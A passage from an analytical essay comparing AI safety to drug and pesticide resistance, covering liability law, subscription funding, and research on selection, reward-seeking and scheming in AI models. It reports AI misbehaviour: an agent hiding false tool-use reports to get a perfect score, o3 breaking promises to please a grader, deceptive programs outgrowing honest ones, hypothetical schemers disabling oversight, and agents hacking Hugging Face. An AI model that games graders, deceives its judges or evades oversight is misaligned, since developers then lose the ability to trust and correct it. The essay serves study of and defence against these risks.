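c / n < b < c

Suppose there are 100 farmers (n), and each one who skips the refuge saves $1,000 (b) but causes a $5,000 loss (c) that all 100 share equally. A farmer who skips it bears only $50 of that loss and comes out $950 ahead. If all 100 skip it, each saves $1,000 but loses $5,000. If one farmer owned all the land, n would be 1 and the conflict between individual and shared interests would disappear.

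A shared AI safety test can create a similar conflict. A developer who trains models to pass it gets better scores and perhaps an earlier release, but the test becomes less informative for customers, regulators and other developers. Developers who keep the test out of training may look worse, which gives them a reason to train their models to pass it too.

The comparison with drugs is looser than it seems. Resistant bacteria can infect any hospital's patients, but a model that has learned to pass a test doesn't make a competitor's models pass it, unless the competitor reuses its weights, output or training data. All developers do depend on the test's credibility, however. If models with perfect scores keep causing harm, a good score will be weaker evidence of safety for every developer's models.

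When a developer releases a system that can copy itself, the damage falls largely on people who never chose to use it, such as the owners of the machines it occupies. Suppose the release earns the developer $2 million and carries a 1% chance of damage costing $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 million, five times the gain. The developer would still profit from the release if it paid for none of the damage, but having to pay for all of it would give the developer a financial reason to hold the system back.

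### Getting farmers to plant refuges

Countries that grow Bt crops have tried to solve the commons problem in different ways. Carrière and colleagues compared four of them.

| Country | Rule on refuges | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mandatory | The seed company, which reports to an industry committee and the regulator | Very successful |
| United States | Mandatory | Seed companies, through contracts that the regulator requires | Poor compliance in many regions, followed by resistance |
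| India | Mandatory | Nobody | Most growers planted no refuge, and resistance appeared within seven years |
| Brazil | Voluntary | Nobody | Perhaps as few as 20% of growers followed the advice, and resistance caused severe losses |

Australian cotton growers sign a contract with the seed company, which inspects their refuges and can refuse to sell to growers who break the rules. The growers' association helps run the system. In the United States, a seed company must stop supplying certain Bt seed to a grower it catches breaking the refuge rules twice in five years. But the ban covers only that company's seed, so the grower can buy from another company.

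India had more than 7.2 million growers of Bt cotton, far too many to inspect. Approved companies supplied ordinary seed for refuges in a separate bag, but most growers didn't plant it. Other sellers offered unauthorised Bt seed with no refuge seed.

Since 2018 the Indian government has promoted bags in which 5% to 10% of the seeds are ordinary ones, so that growers automatically plant a refuge. In China, where the government didn't require refuges, cotton growers created a similar mix by accident. To save money, they began using seed from self-pollinated Bt hybrids, and a quarter of such plants lack the toxin. Resistance in the pink bollworm then declined. A drawback of mixed seed is that the larvae of some pests crawl between plants and may get only a small dose of toxin.

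The comparison suggests that inspection matters, but it can't isolate the effect because Australia also had only one type of Bt crop, one seed company, and growers who remembered earlier crises with resistant insects. A single company isn't enough on its own, since South Africa initially had only one company selling Bt maize, yet few farmers planted refuges and resistance developed quickly.

Refuges don't apply to AI variants, but regulators of AI have the same difficulty with large numbers of users. Like the seed companies, companies that host models or rent out computing power deal directly with users and can cut them off. They would also need to enforce each other's bans to avoid the American loophole. If ten hosting companies each ban only the customers they catch themselves, a customer can lose nine accounts and keep operating on the tenth.

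Where there are too many users to inspect, the hosting service could build in a limit on copying, as the counterpart of mixed seed. Like revocable signatures, this limit wouldn't bind people who run a public model on their own machines.

### Paying for a drug that doctors rarely use

Rationing antibiotics discourages companies from developing new ones, so Britain pays for access to the drugs rather than for the quantity used. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out a fixed yearly fee for each selected drug, based on its value to the health service.

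A panel of experts scores each drug. In England, a drug that scores at least 80% of the available points brings in £20 million a year. Lower-scoring drugs bring in £15 million, £10 million or £5 million, and a drug that scores below 50% gets no contract. The contract initially lasts three years, and the health service can extend it to a total of 15, but not beyond the end of the company's exclusive rights. The company must guarantee supply and may not tie its sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales.

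Under ordinary sales at, say, £1,000 a course, 1,000 extra courses bring the company another £1 million. Under the subscription, extra courses bring in nothing, so the company has no financial reason to encourage unnecessary use. It also gets paid in years when doctors hardly need the drug.

One country can't pay for a new antibiotic by itself. The top fee over 15 years comes to £300 million, so a drug that cost £1 billion to develop would need similar payments from other countries. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* reports a yearly budget of £100 million for contracts in the 2024/2025 round, enough for five drugs at the top rate.

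The expanded scheme has been slow to start. NHS England invited bids in August 2024, but the health minister Sharon Hodgson expected contracts to begin only in the first quarter of 2027 (*Antimicrobials*, written answer to Parliament, 2026). *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026) cites a government progress report from December, which found that the national plan on resistance was not yet having the expected impact. It is too early to know whether the subscriptions will produce new drugs.

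The same idea could help fund the reserve safety tests described earlier, which lose their value if developers use them often. A testing company that charges for each use has a reason to sell as many as possible, and perhaps to please the developers who pay. A fixed yearly fee from a government or a group of developers would remove the incentive to sell more uses. It would also weaken the incentive to please developers, provided that those being tested couldn't cancel the fee after a bad result.

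### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Legal liability is a broader way to make developers pay for the harm they cause, but many laws depend on what somebody intended. In American law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If an AI system has no intentions, a company might escape liability by having the system do what a person could not lawfully do.

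*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), proposes judging AI by objective standards. Such standards compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. The people and companies behind the AI would have to meet them. Users would answer for what an AI does on their behalf, designers for careless design or training, and hosts for offering others a program that they should know is dangerous.

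Ayres and Balkin argue that the law takes people's actual state of mind into account largely to protect their freedom. For example, a speaker who feared punishment for an honest mistake might stay silent. Current AI programs have no freedom to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply to them.

If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defective product rather than a careless journalist. A court would ask whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and kept updating it as new problems appeared.

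The duty to keep updating matters especially for threats that adapt by selection, because a safeguard that was adequate at release may stop working. Ayres and Balkin compare careless design with product liability, where courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Suppose yearly retesting costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $20 million harm from 2% to 1%. Retesting would prevent $200,000 of harm on average, so a developer would struggle to justify skipping it. The AI's lack of harmful intentions would not excuse the omission.

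Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want people to remain responsible, but they are more willing to call an AI's conduct intentional. They argue that intent in law is a tool for assigning responsibility and has never simply described what goes on in a mind. Courts enforce a contract against someone who claims to have signed it as a joke, if the other party reasonably took it seriously, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. On this functional view, a court can attribute intent to an AI for one legal purpose without granting it rights or treating it as a person.

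They would have courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example whether its users include children

To test the second factor, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a working server while they introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched objectives. Courts treat this kind of persistence in people as evidence of purpose.

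Gervais and Nay reject the view that AI cannot have intentions, and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. But the two positions are closer than this suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The main difference is in what a court would examine. Ayres and Balkin concentrate on whether people took reasonable care, while Gervais and Nay also consider how purposeful the system's behaviour was. This can matter because intentional harm usually brings wider liability and fewer defences than carelessness.

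For a threat without goals, reasonable care is a safer test than persistence. A lineage shaped by selection can get past one filter after another even though no single agent has tried anything twice. A court that relied on the persistence factor might mistake selection for purpose, or it might examine one agent at a time, find no persistence and treat the case too lightly. Under a reasonable care test, the court can avoid both mistakes by asking whether the developer should have expected evasive variants to spread. The exact trait may have been impossible to foresee, but the general risk is foreseeable, as antibiotic resistance was after Fleming's warning.

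### What if nobody can be held responsible?

All these proposals need a person or company to answer for the AI. *Law-Following AI* points out that modern law protects even animals by imposing duties on people. *Machines Without Principals* accepts that people who help to shape a machine's decisions can be liable for its wrongs, but suggests that fully autonomous machines may be different. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on this problem. According to the abstract, the law has for two thousand years treated some nonhuman things, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, as legal persons, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced, and some AI agents have no such person behind them.

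Gervais and Nay compare AI with animals, whose owners pay for the harm the animals do. They add that an AI's conduct, unlike an animal's, can and must be traceable to an identifiable person's design choices. It is reasonable to demand this traceability of developers, but an agent descended from an anonymously altered copy of a public model doesn't have it.

Even a developer who can be found may have too little incentive to prevent harm. If a harm costs $10 million and courts identify the developer in only one case in five, the developer's expected liability is $2 million. Courts could restore the incentive by charging five times the harm, or $50 million, but a small company might go bankrupt before paying in full. Lineage records and digital signatures would help more because they make it easier to trace a copy to its source.

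Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, which addresses the bankruptcy problem. An insurer that must pay for harm has reason to inspect a system before release and charge more if it is dangerous. They also suggest pooled compensation funds, which could pay victims even when nobody finds the culprit. Contributions to the fund would have to depend on risk, because if every developer paid the same, a careless one would keep all the savings from carelessness and share the cost of the harm with the rest, which recreates the commons problem.

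Neither insurance nor compensation removes copies that are already spreading. Liability has to work mainly before release, by making developers unwilling to release a system that fails conditions like those described above. A rule for licensed developers also won't stop somebody who ignores the licence. India has a similar problem with mixed seed, which can ensure that growers who buy from approved companies plant a refuge but does nothing about unauthorised seed.

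After copies escape, the law can still regulate the people whose equipment they run on. Ayres and Balkin's duty of care for hosts would cover a company that knowingly rents computers to one of them. It fits poorly when a family's television box is running a copy without their knowledge. The family also has little reason to act, since the copy may slow the box only slightly and do all its other harm elsewhere. Device makers are a better target for regulation because they are far fewer than their customers, easier to find, and able to repair a weakness in millions of machines with one update.

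## What changes when an adapting AI system can also plan?

Bacteria have to wait for useful mutations or genes and can't prepare for a drug before it arrives. An AI system might be able to pass on what it has learned and design successors that get past a safeguard its developers have announced but not yet used. Such a system could adapt faster than a pathogen, though its developers would have tools that doctors lack.

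### How much do learning and design speed up adaptation?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three kinds of adaptation in one mathematical model. In Darwinian adaptation, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population changes only because some lineages leave more descendants. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed adaptation, an individual also creates altered versions of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and that version then learns and reproduces.

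Individuals in the model choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. At the start, one action's chance of success rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses that action 60% of the time, and the others still choose it 40% of the time. The table shows how many generations the population takes, on average, to reduce its lost growth to a given share of the initial loss.

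| Kind of adaptation | 10% of the loss left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one altered version per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten altered versions per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

A short calculation roughly reproduces the middle column. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the right behaviour, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value means closing nine tenths of the gap. Learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, so this takes about 22 generations (0.9²² is about 0.1). With selection alone, the odds of the well-adapted lineage rise by about 8.4% a generation, so they take about 141 generations to go from 1:9,999 to 9:1. An altered version closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, before learning begins.

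Most of the time the Darwinian population takes to adapt is the time a rare lineage needs to become common. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation. A population that learns would still adapt. This weakens the argument for combining safeguards as doctors combine drugs, because a lineage that learns can become resistant without containing a resistant variant at the start.

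The figures depend on favourable assumptions. In this model, learning and redesign always move behaviour in the right direction, but a real AI system could make itself worse. Learning must also close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to beat selection in the long run in this example.

Speed also doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, because testing more versions only gets the system to the wrong target sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* cites an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed when it had falsely reported using a tool.

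Selection on real results can correct such an error, but slowly. If the evaluator aimed for 55% instead of 60%, the lineage with the right behaviour would gain only about 0.5% a generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to make up half of the population. And if a harmful behaviour spreads better than the right one, selection makes the harmful behaviour more common instead of correcting the error, so people have to be able to reject the change themselves.

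### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, does not assume that redesign helps. In this theory, each program can propose successors that differ greatly from itself, and the designs form an endlessly branching tree that never returns to an earlier point. The programs determine which successors they propose, but people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. That allocation is the program's fitness. If y lists how many copies of each program are running, then

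yₜ₊₁ = QFyₜ

where F multiplies each program's number by its fitness and Q gives the chance that it proposes each possible successor.

Fitness need not rise in this model, and can fall towards zero, because a program need not design good successors. A lineage's long-run success depends on its average growth per generation, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose program A leaves three successors but each of its descendants leaves one, while program B leaves one successor but each of its descendants leaves two. A's lineage leads by 3 to 1 after one generation, but B's leads by 4 to 3 after three generations and keeps doubling. A test of how fast a system copies itself today could therefore fail to identify the lineage that will spread furthest.

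The main theorem also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever makes exact copies of itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Suppose that value is 2 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' successors are locked, so the number of unlocked programs can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 a generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 grows faster than that and eventually outnumbers both the unlocked programs and the locked lines of lower fitness.

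This is good news only if fitness measures what people want. In a case Harris considers, people judge the programs, so a program gains fitness both by being capable and by deceiving its judges. If the two contributions add up and evolve independently, the population approaches the maximum of both. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. An honest program with maximum capability leaves 10 successors for every 13 left by an equally capable program that is also maximally deceptive. If the two lines start at the same size, the deceptive line is about 14 times as large after ten generations.

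Harris suggests judging programs by objective results, such as performance on a defined task, because this removes the selection for deceiving people. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the task. The simulated market of AI agents also made wrong answers more common, even though it paid agents by an automatic rule and had no human judge to deceive.

The theory leaves out much of what planning would add. Its programs don't communicate, merge their code, or respond to rivals or to people. High average fitness also gives little reassurance if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

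### What developers can do that doctors can't

AI developers still choose most of a system's successors, because a new version can't run until somebody gives it computing power, whereas a doctor can't decide which bacteria in a patient will divide. Developers can also control the pace. If a system could produce a new generation every day but a safety review takes five days, requiring approval for each generation slows adaptation to a fifth of its possible speed. The wait puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals move faster.

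Developers can copy a model exactly, so they can put hundreds of copies in the same situation, or change one thing for half of them and compare the results. A doctor can't treat the same infection twice from the same starting point. Developers can also go back to saved versions of a model, which resemble Harris's locked reserve copies.

Inspecting a model's internal computations may work better against a model that plans than against a lineage that has evolved to pass repeated inspections. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that a model has little deliberate control over how these computations look at a low level. A planning model might therefore find it harder to fool such an inspection than a test of its behaviour. But they add that unintelligent changes in the computations could still fool an unreliable method. Selection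 can favour such changes.

As with gates on copying, these advantages shrink when other people hold the weights.

### How selection can produce goals

Selection can create goals even though it doesn't need them, as it did in humans. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, gives examples such as the desire for status or for children. Selection favoured these motives in some of our ancestors, and they now lead people to plan very different lives.

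Reinforcement learning might do something similar to AI. It scores a model's behaviour and strengthens whatever inside the model produced high scores. Mallen and Shlegeris use "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation in an AI that influences its actions. Their behavioural selection model predicts that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

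Different motives can cause the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a coding agent and score it by the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. Any of the motives in this table could lead to a high score.

| What drives the agent | Why it scores well in training | What it might do once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It wants the score itself | Whatever it thinks a grader would reward |
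| Scheming | It wants something later, such as long-term power, and must score well to be put into use | Disable oversight or try to take power |
| A mixture of narrow habits | Each habit, such as satisfying the tests, happens to raise the score | Often much the same as in training, depending on the habits |

Training on varied tasks favours general motives over separate habits. Suppose one agent has learned separate habits that work on 90 of 100 kinds of task, while another works out what each grader wants and succeeds on all 100. If the two approaches started with equal influence, and influence grew in proportion to success, the second would have about eight times as much as the first after 20 rounds. But developers may use only a few kinds of scoring, and then a few habits would be enough. Habits also need less reasoning, and current models often never discover behaviour that would score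 better. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat selection as one of several influences on motives. The follow-up adds that an AI's own reflection may matter more, and that ideas passed between AI systems could change the systems' motives during use.

There is some evidence that training pushes models towards seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run for capability that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

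| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | When they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each condition had about 300 trials, so sampling error can't explain either gap. Across 14 coding tests, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, while their response to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a different model, training to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

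These results make it likely that selection for high scores can produce something that works like a goal. They don't show how common this is in released models, which also receive safety training. They also don't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, a distinction that Højmark and colleagues deliberately left out of their measure.

### Do capable models fail in a consistent direction?

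An AI that pursues the wrong goal should tend to make the same kind of error repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors are consistent or scattered. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. They split the errors into two parts:

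error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the attempts differ from each other. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every attempt fails in the same way, to 1, when the failures are entirely scattered.

Attempted software repairs have to pass a set of automatic checks. Suppose a model passes a given check in 70% of its attempts, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 0.30, which is the sum of bias², (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of that error, 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%.

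Errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models may think longer about harder problems, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still more scattered. They call this increase in scatter on long tasks their most robust finding. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as scattered or more so.

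In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so the models improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

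In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the commentator RobertM objects that this conclusion relies on an unusual meaning of "incoherent". A model that makes almost no errors can still count as highly incoherent if those few errors are scattered. On the coding measure, a model that passes a single check with probability p has an error-incoherence of p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is just p. A model that passes 99% of the time therefore scores 99%, however purposeful it is. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

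The comparison of long and short attempts is less open to this objection, because the two groups had similar accuracy. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the result, that a long chain of reasoning may be able to make more of the possible answers look plausible. That would be a property of the questions, and we could infer little about the models from it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies.

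The experiments are reasonable evidence that the models of 2025 often failed erratically on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a particular threat has goals. A habit that spreads by selection can cause very consistent errors without any goal, as in the simulated market, where nearly all the surviving agents got their sums wrong. A scheming model that sabotages one task in 50 would look erratic. The difference between erratic and consistent errors does matter for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias stayed the same. Repeating a task can therefore reduce scattered errors, but not a fault that every copy has inherited.

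### What if developers misjudge the threat?

Developers can be wrong about a threat in either direction, and the mistakes have different costs.

| | Developers assume it has goals | Developers assume selection alone |
|---|---|---|
| **It has goals** | Secrecy, monitoring and perhaps deals can change its behaviour | It learns what the tests look for, behaves well during them and waits |
| **Selection alone produced it** | They spend time on threats, offers and a search for motives while the variants multiply | Removal, limits on copying and repeated testing address the cause |

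Underestimating a planner can lead to a sudden and serious loss. If safeguards rotated on a preset schedule, for example, a scheming model would know when to act. A long record of good behaviour would also be misleading, because the model may have been waiting for a chance to act.

Looking for a plan where none exists usually does less harm at first, but the harm grows as the variants multiply during the investigation. Developers may also judge a faulty lineage safe because no agent in it seems to intend harm.

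Let P be the chance that the threat has goals, M the cost of treating a planner as merely selected, and W the cost of treating a merely selected threat as a planner. If developers could prepare for only one of these, they should prepare for a planner when

PM > (1 − P)W

If M is 50 and W is 5, this holds whenever P is above about 9%, so a modest suspicion can justify secrecy and close monitoring. But if delay lets the variants multiply until W also reaches 50, the threshold rises to 50%.

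Developers can often guard against both a scheming AI and an evolving population of AIs. They can keep a test secret and still repeat it every generation, or remove a harmful variant now and study a saved copy later. Rewarding confessions is an exception, because it might get a schemer to reveal information but could select for false confessions in an evolving population.

### What would tell the cases apart?

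The most direct test is to announce a change and look for a response before it takes effect. Developers could take many exact copies of a model and stop all retraining and copying. They would tell half the copies that a test next week will decide which of them to keep, and tell the other half about an irrelevant change. A habit that responds only to selection should stay equally common in both halves, because nobody has yet removed or copied anything. If it immediately becomes rarer among the copies told about the test, the model is probably responding to an expected consequence.

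A model may treat a simple announcement as an instruction or recognise that it is in an experiment. In one case described by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences to be a test and wrote the code the user wanted. To avoid these problems, they put the information in training documents instead of the prompt. Their experiment on o3 is the closest existing version of the announcement test, because the model's behaviour changed with what the documents said about rewards, not with any reward it had received for the choice.

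A response to the announcement doesn't prove bad intent, because a well-behaved assistant should also change its plans when it learns something relevant. The worrying result is a model that follows the grader when it knows its developers want something else. A lack of response is weaker evidence, because a schemer might ignore the announcement to avoid giving itself away.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test" that can distinguish between some of the motives. Developers credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the behaviour out. A model that wants to stay in use should refuse, but so should one with the values its developers intended, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a model has those values.

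Developers can also block the route by which an agent causes harm. A planner may find another route within the same run, whereas a lineage with a fixed habit usually changes route only after a variant with a different habit appears and spreads. Some agents have learned to try alternatives routinely, so switching routes within a run is at best suggestive evidence of planning.

Reading a model's reasoning helps detect reward-seeking, but it misses some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Investigators sometimes have little other evidence, as when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why OpenAI's agents had jointly hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

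Whether a lineage plans can also change over time. The earlier version of o3 responded only moderately to what it had learned about the grader, while the later version from the same training run responded strongly. Developers who find no sign of planning in a lineage therefore need to test its later versions too.
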